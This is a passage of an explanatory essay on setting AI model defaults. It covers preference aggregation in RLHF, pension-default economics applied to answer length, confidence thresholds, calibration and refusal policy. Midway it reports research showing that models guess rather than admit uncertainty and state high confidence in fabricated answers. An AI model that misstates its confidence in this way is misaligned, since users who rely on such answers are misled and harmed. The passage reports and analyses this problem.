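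The way developers process preference data also affects whether training favours the median or the average. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several people's opinions on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and when preferences are single-peaked, the median setting wins all of them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF also follows majorities when a single person labels each comparison. *The Sign Estimator* proposes moving training towards the average by fitting which answer people prefer, not exactly how strongly they prefer it. It proves that, under natural conditions, this recovers the direction of the population's average preference.

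### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how badly preference training can serve users on average. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers. They calculate it for the worst case over all possible populations, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

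Users choose between answers according to the standard formula, but with their own utilities, multiplied by a number $\beta$, in place of the shared scores. A higher $\beta$ means that choices follow utilities more closely. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. NLHF achieves this figure exactly. If the developer lets the tuned model move as far as it likes from the original, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of it.

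| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a perfect answer over a worthless one | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Surprisingly, the guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably. When people sometimes choose the option they like less, their comparisons give some information about how much they care. Someone who chooses A only 55% of the time can't have a strong preference, but someone who always chooses A might like it slightly more or enormously more.

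The proof of the lower limit uses a small minority with strong preferences. For example, when $\beta = 5$, suppose about 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every answer wins half of its comparisons, so the comparisons can't distinguish the special answer from the others. But its average utility is about 0.20, while each of the others averages about 0.08.

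RLHF can do much worse when the tuned model has to stay close to the original, as it does in practice. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. In their example, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the original model hardly ever writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the one between the two answers that the original model actually writes.

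In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They studied a version of RLHF that limits the size of the reward scores, and traced the exponential growth in distortion to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model writes. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\beta B$, where $B$ is a limit on the logarithm of the mismatch. If some kind of answer is ten times as common in the comparisons as in the original model's output, $B$ is at least 2.3. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

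Developers can act on this reply by collecting comparisons between answers that the model being tuned would actually write. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* also finds that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, so disagreement among users does not by itself make RLHF fail badly.

But none of these guarantees helps much with choosing a setting on a dial. Suppose a user's utility is 1 minus a tenth of the distance from their ideal. The eleven users' average utility is about 0.74 at setting 4 and 0.50 at the worst settings, 0 and 10. The first average is less than 1.5 times the second, so with $\beta = 5$ a method could choose the worst answer length and still meet the best possible guarantee of 2.53.

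### Protecting the users who lose most

The total loss across all users can be low even when a few of them lose a lot. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) therefore trains a model to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group of users. It takes this aim from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

The egalitarian rule, applied to individual users on a dial, gives the midpoint between the lowest and highest settings they want. In the example, only the users at 1 and 10 affect the result, which would still be 5.5 if the other nine users all wanted 2. The rule is also easy to manipulate, since the user at 1 can lower the default to 5 by reporting 0. Applying it to groups makes it less sensitive to one unusual person, but the developer then has to decide who counts as a group.

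Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a more flexible method, which maximises total welfare subject to a limit on how much harm any person or group suffers. The egalitarian rule is a special case. Suppose the developer of the example model decides that nobody should be more than five steps from their ideal. Only settings from 5 to 6 qualify, and 5 has the lowest total distance, at 30. That is just one more than at the median, and the user at 10 ends up a step closer. This seems a worthwhile trade-off, and the developer can see how much total distance it adds before accepting it. If the limit is 4.5 steps, only 5.5 qualifies and the total rises to 31.5.

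A stricter standard is that no change should make anyone worse off. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, tested a method based on this idea on a simulated robot finding a route to a goal. Two judges both liked short routes, but only one wanted the robot to avoid certain regions. One standard method improved the first judge's score by 1.80 standard deviations and lowered the second's by 0.22. The new method raised both scores, by 0.62 and 0.44. Its average gain, with both judges weighted equally, was smaller, 1.09 compared with 1.77.

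This standard is little use for choosing a default on one dial. If the current default is anywhere between 1 and 10, lowering it hurts the user who wants 10 and raising it hurts the user who wants 1. A developer who followed the standard could never change the default, however poor it was.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) present a method that protects every group in a list at once. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, it reduced the distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 under NLHF to 1.08. It did this by giving different groups different options, so it doesn't produce a shared default.

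### Comparing losses between people

All of this assumes that one user's loss can be compared with another's. A sceptic could object that nobody can observe whether a step is worse for the user at 10 than for the user at 2, so a total of 29 steps has no meaning.

The objection is serious in preference training. Adding 5 points to every score in one user's column of the data can change who is worst off, but it doesn't change that user's choices, which depend only on differences between scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, weighted sums are the only ways to combine people's scores that avoid this problem. They reject the egalitarian rule for this reason and recommend the simple average, since weighting people unequally would need a strong justification.

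Where each person's scale starts doesn't affect which default has the highest average, but the size of its units does. Gölz and colleagues make the units comparable by keeping everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and using the same $\beta$ for all users. This treats a person who chooses their favourite 95% of the time as caring more than one who does so 70% of the time, though the second person might care just as much and read the answers less carefully.

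Richer data can narrow the gap. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person instead of one can reveal the mix of preferences in a population, and that the time people take to choose gives information about how much they care. These methods still rely on a model of how caring shows up in behaviour, so some guesswork remains.

A developer who gave up on comparing users' losses could still hold a vote, because Black's argument uses only each user's own ranking. But they could not say that a setting that makes the model useless to five people is worse than one that slightly irritates six. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that makes weighted sums hard to avoid. If a planner's choices under uncertainty are consistent in the standard sense, and the planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is, then the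 planner must be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities, though the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

A developer may not need precise weights. Suppose each step costs the four users with ideals of 7 or more $w$ times as much as it costs the others, and loss is proportional to distance. The setting with the lowest total loss is then:

| $w$ | Best setting |
| --- | --- |
| 0.75 to 1.25 | 4 |
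| 1.25 to 1.75 | 5 |
| 1.75 to 3.5 | 7 |
| Above 3.5 | 9 |

A rough estimate is enough to choose between 4 and 9, but not between 4 and 5. For answer length, the developer could start by comparing the seconds users spend skimming an answer that is too long with the seconds they spend asking for more when it is too short. Some users value their time more than others, but those who want long answers would have to value a second nearly twice as much as other users do before the best setting moved from 4 to 7.

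## The case for designing the default around users who can change it

If each user's loss is the distance between the default and the setting they want, a default of 4 gives the lowest total loss, 29 steps, but only if all eleven users keep it. A user who wants a 9 can type "explain this in detail", and their loss is then the effort of typing that request rather than five steps. The developer can therefore give more weight to users who will keep the default than to those who will change it.

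Economists have developed this idea mainly for the 401(k), an American workplace pension in which employees choose what share of their pay to save. The employer sets a default rate for new employees who don't choose one. This is much like choosing a default answer length for an AI model, because the options lie on a single scale, people's ideal settings differ, and whoever sets the default can't observe them.

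### The as-if cost

People often keep a default that doesn't suit them, as if changing it were a burden. Goldin and Reck (2022), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, found that a planner can't work out the best policy without deciding how much of this apparent burden is real. Their model, set out in a 2020 version of the paper, starts with how much each user likes each setting, then adds two things.

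The as-if cost is the burden that users act as though they bear when they override a default. A user with an as-if cost of 3 overrides any default more than 3 steps from their ideal and puts up with the rest. The real share is the fraction of that cost that actually makes the user worse off. A developer can estimate the as-if cost by watching how bad a default has to be before people change it, but this doesn't reveal the real share, because a user who finds the menu exhausting and a user who never noticed it both do nothing.

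In terms of losses, user $i$ overrides a default $d$ when the loss from keeping it, $\ell_i(d)$, is greater than the as-if cost $\gamma_i$. If $\pi_i$ is the real share, between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{total loss} = \sum_{i \text{ stays}} \ell_i(d) + \sum_{i \text{ overrides}} \pi_i \gamma_i$$

Users who override lose nothing else, because the model assumes that they move to their ideal setting.

The real share of the as-if cost depends on why people keep the default. If changing a setting takes effort and users judge that effort correctly, all of it is real. If they expect the change to take ten minutes and it takes one, a tenth is real. If it never occurs to them that they could change anything, none is. If they are impatient and count future benefits at two thirds of their true value, they make a change only when the benefit is at least one and a half times the effort, so two thirds of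 the as-if cost is real.

### Eleven users who can override

Suppose each of the eleven users has an as-if cost of 3. The developer can also set no default and make everyone pick a setting, which economists call active choice.

| Default | Users who override | Loss of those who stay | Total if the cost is fully real | Total if a third is real | Total if none is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
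| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | 22 | 16 | 13 |
| 9 | 7 | 3 | 24 | 10 | 3 |
| None (active choice) | 11 | 0 | 33 | 11 | 0 |

If users who override the default really lose the full 3, the best default is 3, not the median. The users at 9, 9 and 10 would override a default of either 3 or 4, so they each lose 3 in both cases. The user at 7 also loses 3 in both cases, by overriding a default of 3 or keeping a default of 4. The choice therefore depends on the seven users with ideals from 1 to 5. Moving the default from 3 to 4 takes it 1 further from five of them and 1 closer to the other two, which adds 3 to the total loss.

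Because users can override the default, no user here loses more than 3. The higher this cap, the more users with distant ideals affect which default is best. If the as-if cost is fully real and above 6, the median is again the best default.

Active choice puts the burden of choosing on all eleven users, including those who would have been happy with a 3, so it is the worst policy in the table if that burden is fully real. If none of it is real, active choice is the best policy, because nobody loses anything by choosing and the only losses come from users staying with a setting that doesn't suit them. For example, the user at 1 keeps a default of 4 because changing it seems as bad as being three steps from their preferred setting. If changing it would in fact have been no burden, this user has lost three steps for no reason.

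Between these extremes, the best default is 9. It is a fairly good fit for the four users who want long answers, and it is so far from what the other seven want that they all override it. Active choice is best if less than a quarter of the as-if cost is real, 9 is best from a quarter to four ninths, and 3 is best above that, so the median isn't best at any share.

### Minimising overrides

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, proposed three simpler options for planners who can't measure people's welfare directly: pick what the majority would choose if asked, require everyone to choose, or pick the default that the fewest people leave. They noted that what the majority would choose may depend on people's starting point. They also doubted that requiring a choice avoids paternalism, since many employees don't want to have to choose. Their argument for the third option is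 that people who keep a default are presumably satisfied enough with it.

In the example this rule picks 4, which only three users override, but the total loss is lower at 3, which four users override. Goldin and Reck point out that a planner who counts overrides ignores the preferences of everyone who would stay under either default, even though these people get whatever the planner picks. They prove that the rule gives the best default if enough of the as-if cost is real and three other conditions hold. People's as-if costs must be unrelated to their ideals, everyone's loss must grow in the same way in both directions from their ideal, and ideals must cluster symmetrically around one value. The eleven users' ideals don't meet the last condition, because they form one cluster around 2 and 3 and another around 9.

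The rule has worked well for pensions. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) compared several explanations of why employees stick with defaults. They found a reasonably robust case for setting the default contribution at either the highest rate the employer matches or, more surprisingly, zero. Goldin and Reck report that the best default was much the same whichever explanation was right, which suggests that an employer doesn't need to know how much of the as-if cost is real.

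Goldin and Reck replied that this is true only if the employer has to have a default. They reanalysed data from one firm, which added 50 cents to every dollar employees saved, up to 6% of pay. They estimated that an employee on the median salary of $40,000 behaved on average as though changing the savings rate cost about $2,000. Among defaults from 0% to 15%, the best was 6%, whatever share of that $2,000 was a real cost to the employee. It was also the default that the fewest employees would leave. But when the employer could also require employees to choose a rate, requiring a choice was best if less than 8% of the cost was real, or about $160 for the median employee. Otherwise, the 6% default was best.

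Goldin and Reck suspect that the true figure is below 8%. At the median employee's wage of $19 an hour, $160 is more than eight hours' work, which seems too long for filling in a pension form. They also point out that some of Bernheim and colleagues' own calibrations imply a real share of about 1%. Bernheim and colleagues had set aside defaults extreme enough to make everyone choose, because the rates would exceed legal limits. But an employer can get the same effect by making the choice a condition of employment.

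Even so, an employer who is unsure of the real share should probably keep the default. By Goldin and Reck's estimates, the 6% default leaves employees worse off by 0.4% to 0.5% of annual pay than if everyone got their ideal rate at no cost, while active choice leaves them worse off by 0% to 4.4%. If every real share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected loss is 0.4% under the default and 2.3% under active choice. The default also does better for the eleven users, but by a much narrower margin, with an expected total of 13 at a default of 3 and 16.5 under active choice.

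### When it is better for people to leave

When as-if costs are small, only users whose ideals are close to the default keep it. Someone whose ideal is exactly the default loses nothing by staying, while someone about to override it loses an amount equal to the full as-if cost. Close to a user's ideal, loss usually grows with the square of distance, so the average loss among those who stay is a third of the as-if cost. Had they overridden the default, they would have lost only the real part of that cost. Staying is therefore better for them on average if more than a third of the as-if cost is real, and worse if less is.

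Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell (2021), in *Optimal Default Options*, proved a general version of this result. The best default is approximately the one that minimises a weighted count of overrides, in which each user's weight is

$$\eta \left(1 - \frac{1}{3\beta}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the user's real cost of overriding relative to the average, and $\beta$ is the share of the as-if cost that is real. The weight is negative when $\beta$ is below a third. If that is true of every user, the developer should choose the default that the most users will override. An unweighted count is good enough if users' ideal settings are unrelated to their costs and biases. The result doesn't require a symmetrical loss or a single cluster of ideals, so the rule is less fragile than Goldin and Reck's conditions suggest.

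The result changes if there are only a few options. When as-if costs are small compared with the gaps between options, the only people who keep the default are those who already prefer it, and they lose nothing. Every override avoided is then a gain, and the weight is $\eta$. So if a company offers three answer lengths and users can switch easily, the best default is roughly the most popular length, with extra weight given to people who find switching hard.

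### Deliberately bad defaults

Procrastination is another argument for defaults that people will want to leave. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2005), in *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, model employees who can change their savings rate in any pay period. Nine times out of ten, changing it takes effort worth a tenth of a pay cheque; otherwise it takes none. The employees count future losses at two thirds of their true size and wrongly believe that they will stop procrastinating next time. In the version that Choi and colleagues consider most plausible, a savings rate ten percentage points from the ideal costs a tenth of a pay cheque every period, and the loss grows with the square of the distance.

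Consider an employee whose default rate is seven points from their ideal, which loses them 0.049 of a pay cheque each period. Changing the rate today takes effort equivalent to losing 0.1 of a pay cheque. If they wait, they expect to lose 0.049 and then make an effort equivalent to 0.09 on average, for a total of 0.139. They give future losses two thirds of the weight of present ones, so the total counts as 0.093, which is less than 0.1, and they wait. They reason the same way each period and change the rate only when it happens to take no effort. On average, they spend nine more periods at the wrong rate and lose about 0.44 of a pay cheque.

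An employee whose default is eight points from their ideal has an expected loss of only 0.09, about four fifths less than one whose default is seven points away. At eight points, the loss from waiting seems to the employee slightly greater than 0.1, so they act at once.

Because of this effect, the best default may be at one end of the scale. But for one health company, Choi and colleagues calculated a best default of either 2% or 14%, depending on how they estimated employees' ideal rates. An employer who set a deliberately bad default based on a poor estimate could easily pick the wrong end.

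Carroll, Choi and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), extend the analysis to active choice. In their model, the effort required varies over a range, and employees know that they procrastinate. When employees differ in their ideal savings rates but are alike in everything else, there are three candidates for the best policy:

- A default in the middle of the range is best if people procrastinate little and want similar things.
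- A default towards one end is best if they procrastinate little and want very different things. It pushes people with distant ideals into acting at once, and it lets those nearby wait for a convenient moment.
- Active choice is best if they procrastinate a lot and want different things. The stronger the tendency to procrastinate, the less their needs have to differ, and beyond a certain point active choice is always best.

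It isn't clear how much of the as-if cost in pensions comes from procrastination. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, ran an experiment with employees in Afghanistan who could save part of their salaries. They attribute the default's effect largely to impatience and to the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans. That effort is a real cost, and impatience alone leaves much of the as-if cost real. If impatient people give the future two thirds of the weight they give the present, and know that they procrastinate, then two thirds of the as-if cost is real, far above Goldin and Reck's 8%. The share can fall near zero only if many people are inattentive or keep believing that they will change their savings plan tomorrow.

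### Users who know less than the provider

The argument so far assumes that people who make a choice choose well. Carroll and colleagues say their results apply only when people know more about their own needs than the planner does. They think this is true of savings rates. When a survey asked employees for their ideal rate, the average answer was 14%, close to what many financial experts would recommend. But they don't think it is true of investments, which ordinary households tend to choose less well than professional planners. So they suggest that an employer could require employees to choose a savings rate but provide a default for where the money goes.

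Thaler and Sunstein describe a study that supports the distinction. Researchers showed employees the likely retirement income from three unlabelled portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. These employees had actively chosen their portfolios, but most would have been happier with a default set at the median.

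Even small mistakes can undermine active choice. In Goldin and Reck's pension estimates, active choice is never the best policy once people who choose for themselves save about 7% too little on average, even if none of the as-if cost is real. In the running example, if each of the eleven users picked a setting one step away from the one that suits them best, active choice would leave a total loss of 11 instead of 0.

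People who know little may also treat a default as a recommendation. According to Carroll and colleagues, when one company began enrolling new employees in a default investment fund, employees who weren't subject to the policy also moved money towards that fund, but they didn't move towards the default savings rate. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2022) found in a laboratory experiment that people are more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. If a default looks like advice, a deliberately bad one will mislead some people into keeping it because they believe someone chose it for their benefit.

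Answer length is more like a savings rate, since most users can tell when an answer is longer than they wanted. Hedging is more like choosing investments, because users would need to know how often the model is wrong on their subject to judge how many caveats would serve them best, and the developer is better placed to measure that.

### Overriding an AI model's default

Changing a chatbot's answer takes much less effort than changing a pension. A user can type "shorter" and see the result within seconds. Suppose this lowers the as-if cost for the eleven users from 3 to 1, and that the cost is fully real. The total loss is then 9 at settings 2, 3 and 9, each of which is ideal for two users, and no default gives a total above 11. For users like these, the developer could pick almost any setting without doing much harm.

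Being able to change a default helps users less if they have to keep repeating the change. A new employee only has to change a savings rate once, but an instruction typed in one conversation doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. Someone who uses a chatbot several times a day may therefore type the same short instruction hundreds of times a year, or put up with a slightly wrong default because no single answer is bad enough to complain about. A saved preference avoids the repetition, but only if the user knows the option exists.

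Not knowing what to ask for is a more serious obstacle. Users can see that an answer is long, but they can't see what a short one leaves out, and a beginner may not realise that anything is missing. For example, someone who asks how to end a tenancy and gets two correct sentences about notice periods has no reason to type "longer" if they have never heard of deposit deadlines. In Goldin and Reck's terms, this user's as-if cost is unlimited, though none of it is a real cost.

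The best default can depend on which users override it. Suppose the seven users with ideals from 1 to 5 will ask for shorter answers at a loss of 1 each, while the four who would be best served by long answers never ask for more. The best default is then 9, with a total loss of 10, compared with 25 at the median. Now suppose the four will ask for more detail at a loss of 1 each and the other seven never change anything. The best default is then 3, with a total loss of 11. The eleven ideals are the same in both cases, so a developer who knew all of them could still choose badly without knowing who overrides.

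A developer who minimised overrides could go wrong for the same reason. In the first case, two users override a default of 2 or 3, three override 4, five override 5 and seven override 9. The developer would therefore pick 2 or 3, even though the total loss at 3 is 28, nearly three times the total at 9. The count excludes the four users who lose most at 3, because they never ask for a different setting. This case fails Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell's condition for using an unweighted count, which is that people's ideals are unrelated to their costs and biases.

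Active choice is also harder to arrange for a chatbot than for a pension. A company could ask new users to pick an answer length before their first question, but few of them would know how long an answer a setting of 4 produces. Working that out takes effort, and Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell leave this kind of effort out of their model. Some users would skip the question, so the company would still need a fallback. The chatbot could instead ask about each request, as the older ChatGPT did when it asked whether the archery calculations were for a game, a story or real archery, but users would then have to make the effort repeatedly.

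A deliberately bad default is even riskier. An employee who dislikes the default savings rate can't easily take the pension elsewhere, but a chatbot user who dislikes the answers can switch to a competitor or stop asking. Where a provider doesn't let users override a default, as with some refusals, the developer must again compare the losses of all users.

A more promising approach is to make overriding the default easier for people who don't know what to ask for. Carroll and colleagues describe a scheme called Quick Enrollment, in which employees who hadn't joined their pension received a postcard with a savings rate and an investment already filled in, which they only had to sign and post back. This and a similar online version raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points. A chatbot could similarly end a short answer about tenancies with an offer to explain the deposit deadlines,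 so the user only has to say yes.

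## The case for setting some dials by accuracy and harm

Voting, adding up losses and planning for overrides all start from the settings that users want. This makes sense for answer length, because the user is the one who reads the answer. But if a model gets 70% of its answers about drug interactions right, a claim of 95% reliability is false however many users prefer it. And how strict the model is can affect people who had no say in the setting, such as a neighbour someone poisons with the help of an answer.

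Answer length mostly affects the user's comfort, so taste is a reasonable guide. Hedging affects whether the user makes a mistake, so the best setting depends on how often the model is right and how much a mistake would harm this user. Refusal strictness affects people outside the conversation, whose interests count whatever the user prefers. Shirali and colleagues accept that one shared way of answering may be better where truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

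Real dials mix taste with accuracy and harm to some degree. A short answer can leave out a deadline the user needed, and a heavily hedged one takes longer to read. So a developer may have to separate the part of a dial that is a matter of taste from the rest.

### When a model should say "I don't know"

Suppose a user asks a factual question. A right answer is worth 1 to this user, a wrong one costs $k$, and "I don't know" is worth 0. If the chance that the model's answer is right is $p$, then answering is worth

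$$p - (1 - p)\,k$$

on average. This is greater than 0 when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

So the model should answer only if its confidence is above $k/(1+k)$. This threshold depends on the user's stakes, as the table below shows for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

| Cost of a wrong answer ($k$) | Confidence needed | Average value of answering at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
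| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

Someone checking a fact for a pub quiz might have a $k$ of 1, and someone about to combine two medicines might have a $k$ of 9. They could have the same taste in writing and still need the model to behave differently.

"I don't know" can be worth more than 0 if it leads the user to a better source. If it is worth $b$, the threshold rises to $(k+b)/(1+k)$. For example, if a user's $k$ is 1 and asking a pharmacist instead is worth 0.5 after accounting for the effort, the model needs to be 75% confident rather than 50%.

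In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests of AI models reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This sets $k$ to 0, so a model always does best by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined work this way. They also asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

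They propose putting a confidence threshold in the test's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Solving the rule above, $t = k/(1+k)$, for $k$ gives this same penalty. For example, a 90% threshold gives a penalty of 9 points.

If the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, a single model can be the best at every threshold, because it can adjust how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that without a stated threshold, no single model is best in general unless it is always right. Chatbots usually aren't given a threshold, because few users say how much a mistake would matter to them. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect real-world harm, but they consider this impractical for tests because the harm depends on the problem, the application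 and the users.

A developer could still pick one threshold for everyone. Suppose that nine of the eleven users in the running example have a $k$ of 1 and two have a $k$ of 9, and that a right answer is worth the same to all of them. The median user's threshold is 50%, so a model that used it would answer when it was 60% confident. On average, the nine would then gain 0.2 each and the two would lose 3.0 each, for a total of −4.2. The threshold that maximises the total is about 71%, based on the mean $k$ of about 2.45. So a few users with high stakes should make the model noticeably more careful for everyone, even though most users would be better off with a less careful one.

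### Accurate confidence for everyone

A developer can often avoid choosing a threshold by having the model give the chance that its answer is right. At 80% confidence, the nine users with low stakes can rely on the answer, and the two with high stakes can treat it as "I don't know". The total is then 5.4, compared with 3.4 if all eleven rely on the answer. The model behaves the same way towards every user, and each user applies their own threshold.

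This only works if the stated confidence is accurate. When a model states 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time, a property statisticians call calibration. If it is right only 60% of the time, a user with a $k$ of 3, who needs at least 75% confidence, will rely on these answers and lose 0.6 per answer on average. If the model instead states 60% confidence when it is right 90% of the time, the same user will discard answers worth 0.6 each on average.

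Users who want to make good decisions therefore have no reason to disagree about how confident the model should claim to be. The threshold can vary from user to user, but the stated confidence should be accurate for all of them. Some users may prefer to read confident answers, but a developer can satisfy that preference about tone by cutting vague caveats without changing the stated confidence.

A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) how confident they were in their answers. The models reported moderate confidence in correct answers and high confidence in fabricated ones. In random pairs of one correct and one fabricated answer, the correct one had the higher confidence only 28% to 36% of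 the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports instead that wrong answers usually came with lower confidence than right ones, though confidence in them often remained high. For one DeepSeek configuration, average confidence was nearly identical for right and wrong answers. The two papers used different models and questions, which may explain the conflict. In both, a developer who passed on the model's own confidence figure unchanged would mislead users.

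The developer can correct some of this by testing the model on questions with known answers. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 70% of the time, the chatbot can display 70%. This could work even if the model is right more often when it states lower confidence, as long as the pattern is consistent. It helps much less if right and wrong answers come with the same confidence. The developer can then do no better than display the model's average accuracy on that sort of question with every answer, which is honest but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

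Kalai and colleagues suggest another check, which doesn't require the model to output a number. An auditor gives the model the same questions with different thresholds and measures how often it answers and how often it is wrong. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions, and the answers it still gives should be right often enough to justify the risk.

User ratings are less suitable than accuracy and harm for setting these defaults, partly because people comparing answers often prefer a confident one to a hedged one (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025).

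Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the simple rule treats all mistakes as equally bad and overlooks ways to signal doubt other than saying "I don't know", such as leaving out details or asking a question. A single confidence figure for a biography with forty claims also wouldn't show which claims are doubtful. Explicit probabilities can sound odd, too. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model saying it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. Whether to write "80%" or "probably" is partly a matter of taste, though "probably" is less useful to someone who needs to be at least 75% sure.

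### Refusal as a policy for every possible sender

A similar calculation applies to refusals. Suppose a message comes from someone who intends harm with probability $q$, and from an honest user otherwise. An answer is worth $B$ to an honest user and does harm $H$ if it goes to someone who misuses it. If a refusal is worth 0, the model should answer when

$$(1-q)\,B > q\,H, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad q < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

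If $k = H/B$, the chance that the sender is honest must be greater than $k/(1+k)$. This is the same threshold as for hedging, with honesty in place of accuracy. But a user who accepts a high risk of a wrong answer mostly risks their own interests, whereas a user who wants the model to risk more misuse would put other people's interests at risk.

$H$ should include only the harm that the answer adds. If a would-be burglar could find the same explanation of locks in any library, refusing to give it prevents very little harm, so $H$ is small even if burglars do a lot of damage.

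A model normally can't identify who sent a message. OpenAI explains that it has only the information in the interaction, which rarely includes the user's full situation or intent. If an honest user and a dangerous one send the same words in the same context, the model has no basis for treating them differently, so its response is in effect a policy for everyone who might send that message.

Suppose 10,000 people send the same message and 10 of them intend harm. An answer is worth 1 to each of the 9,990 honest senders. If each misuse does harm worth 100, answering everyone produces a net benefit of 8,990, so the model should answer. If each misuse does harm worth 2,000, answering everyone produces a net loss of 10,010, so the model should refuse, even though 99.9% of the people it turns away are honest.

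If the developer held a vote among eleven of the honest senders, all eleven might sincerely vote for an answer, and each would be right that the model could safely answer them. But the developer can't have the model answer them without also having it answer the ten people who intend harm. The honest senders' preferences still matter, because they determine $B$, the value that honest users lose when the model doesn't answer.

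Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly recommends imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and asking which response policy would be best overall. According to the constitution, some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others. Others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could result. The formula gives the same result, since even when $q$ is above one half, the model should answer if $H$ is small enough compared with $B$.

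Asking people why they want to know helps only until they learn that giving a reason gets them an answer. In the case where each misuse does harm worth 2,000, suppose half of the honest senders mention a professional reason, but only one of the ten dangerous senders does. Answering only those who give a reason produces a net benefit of 4,995 minus 2,000, or 2,995. Once all ten dangerous senders learn to give a reason, the result is a net loss of 15,005. The developer should therefore judge a policy by who will send the message once the policy is known. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a hospital's login, is more reliable than a reason anyone can type.

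The developer will have only rough estimates of $q$ and $H$, but these are often good enough. If $H$ is ten times $B$, the model should answer unless more than one sender in eleven intends harm, which is an easy call for most everyday questions. If $H$ is ten million times $B$, the model should answer only if fewer than about one sender in ten million intends harm. Hardly any conversation could provide such strong evidence, so a flat prohibition makes more sense than a fresh estimate each time. (A model can also answer in part or suggest something safer, so the choice is wider than answering or refusing.)

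### Which defaults users may change

OpenAI's Model Spec sorts rules by who may change them and how. OpenAI describes three broad kinds:

| Kind of rule | Examples | What can override it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard rule | Refusing to help someone make a bomb | Nothing a user or developer writes |
| User-level default | Truthfulness, objectivity | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Tone, style | An explicit instruction or the context |

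Hard rules are mostly prohibitions on contributing to catastrophes, causing direct physical harm and breaking the law, among other things. Some depend on the user's characteristics, such as the additional safeguards for people under 18. If two of the most basic rules conflict, OpenAI wants the model to default to doing nothing.

Guidelines are much looser. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI puts as many instructions as possible at this level to avoid being paternalistic.

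Truthfulness and objectivity fall in between. A user can ask the model to argue for a factual position it would otherwise reject, but the model shouldn't drift towards that position just because the user seems to hold it. OpenAI wants an explicit instruction so that the change is visible. This is weaker than requiring the model to express accurate confidence to every user, but it is reasonable. Someone who asks for a speech by an overconfident quack knows not to trust it, though a friend who receives a copy might not know that.

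OpenAI also promises that personalisation in ChatGPT will never override anything above the guideline level, except where the law requires local changes. If past conversations suggest that a user likes confident answers, ChatGPT could adopt a brisker tone, but it shouldn't become less truthful.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and minimising harm (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). OpenAI removed most of its detailed rules about style, which is now meant to depend more on what users prefer (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). So OpenAI now leaves matters of taste more to users, while keeping firm limits on harm.

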